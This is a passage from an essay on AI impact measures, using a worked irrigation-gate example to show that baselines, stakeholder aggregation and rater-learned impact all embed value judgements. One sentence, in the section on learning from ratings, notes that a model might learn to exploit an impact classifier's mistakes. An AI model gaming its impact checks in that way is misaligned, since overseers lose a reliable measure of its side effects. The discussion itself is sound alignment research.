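Choosing which baselines to include is also a value judgement. Suppose an old licence entitles A to 70 units and B to 30. Measured against the licence, acting scores 10 and not acting scores 30. Adding the licence as a fourth baseline brings the average to 20 for acting and 25 for not acting, so the agent acts. If the designer instead leaves out both the licence and equal shares, the averages are 30 for acting and 10 for not acting, so the agent doesn't act. Alexandrova raises the same objection to studying well-being under every existing definition, because there are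 far too many definitions to include and choosing among them requires judging which are plausible.

### Asking the people affected

Another of Alexandrova's rules is to consult the relevant parties. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, on The Brains Blog, she argues that the legitimacy of the science of well-being depends on including the relevant parties, making the value judgements openly and paying attention to conflicts between values, rather than on finding the one true definition.

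Consulting the two farmers deals with imposition better than a declaration does, but they will probably not agree. A's owner may prefer the inaction baseline, while B's owner may prefer equal shares. Alexandrova points out that people disagree even within one community, and that any method for resolving their disagreement is itself normative.

Naiff and Goel suggest a cautious method, which is to treat an act as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. The combined measure is the highest individual one:

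$$d_{A,B}=\max(d_A,\,d_B).$$

Suppose A's owner measures losses against inaction and B's owner measures them against equal shares. Acting scores 40 on the first baseline and 10 on the second, while leaving the gate alone scores 0 and 50. The agent chooses the option with the lower maximum score, so it acts. But if A's owner reports 60 instead of 40, the agent leaves the gate alone. The rule gives most influence to whoever reports the largest number, so it needs a common scale that both owners accept.

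Someone also has to decide who is relevant. The gate may affect people who fish downstream, buyers of B's crops and whoever farms the land in thirty years. Alexandrova thinks the experts should stay in these discussions, because their factual knowledge also informs their judgements about values. An irrigation engineer who knows that B's crops die with less than 15 units has a good reason to propose 15 as a minimum, and the owners may not have thought of it.

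### Learning the baseline from people

Naiff and Goel also consider avoiding a definition of impact by having a model learn a fuzzy notion of it from people's ratings of the effects of an agent's actions. This would happen late in training, when the model already knows a good deal about how the world works, and might involve a separate classifier for impact. Naiff and Goel warn that a model might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

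Learning from ratings still involves a baseline, because each rater compares the outcome with something. Suppose six of ten raters compare the gate's settings with inaction and four with equal shares. The average rating is 28 for acting and 20 for leaving the gate alone, so the model learns that leaving it alone has less impact. If four raters used inaction and six used equal shares, the averages would be 22 and 30, and the model would learn the opposite. Whoever recruits the raters and writes their instructions strongly influences this result.

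Turner's "dumber" policy would learn the baseline from normal behaviour instead. A policy trained on the records of the gate's previous operators would copy them, whether they always cleared the silt and restored 80 and 20 or always let B's channel block up. Holtman gives an even simpler case, in which an agent treats an impact as bad if its owner presses a dislike button. The owner's judgement then supplies all the detail that the designer left out. If the gate's owner also owns farm A, they probably won't press the button when B's water runs out.
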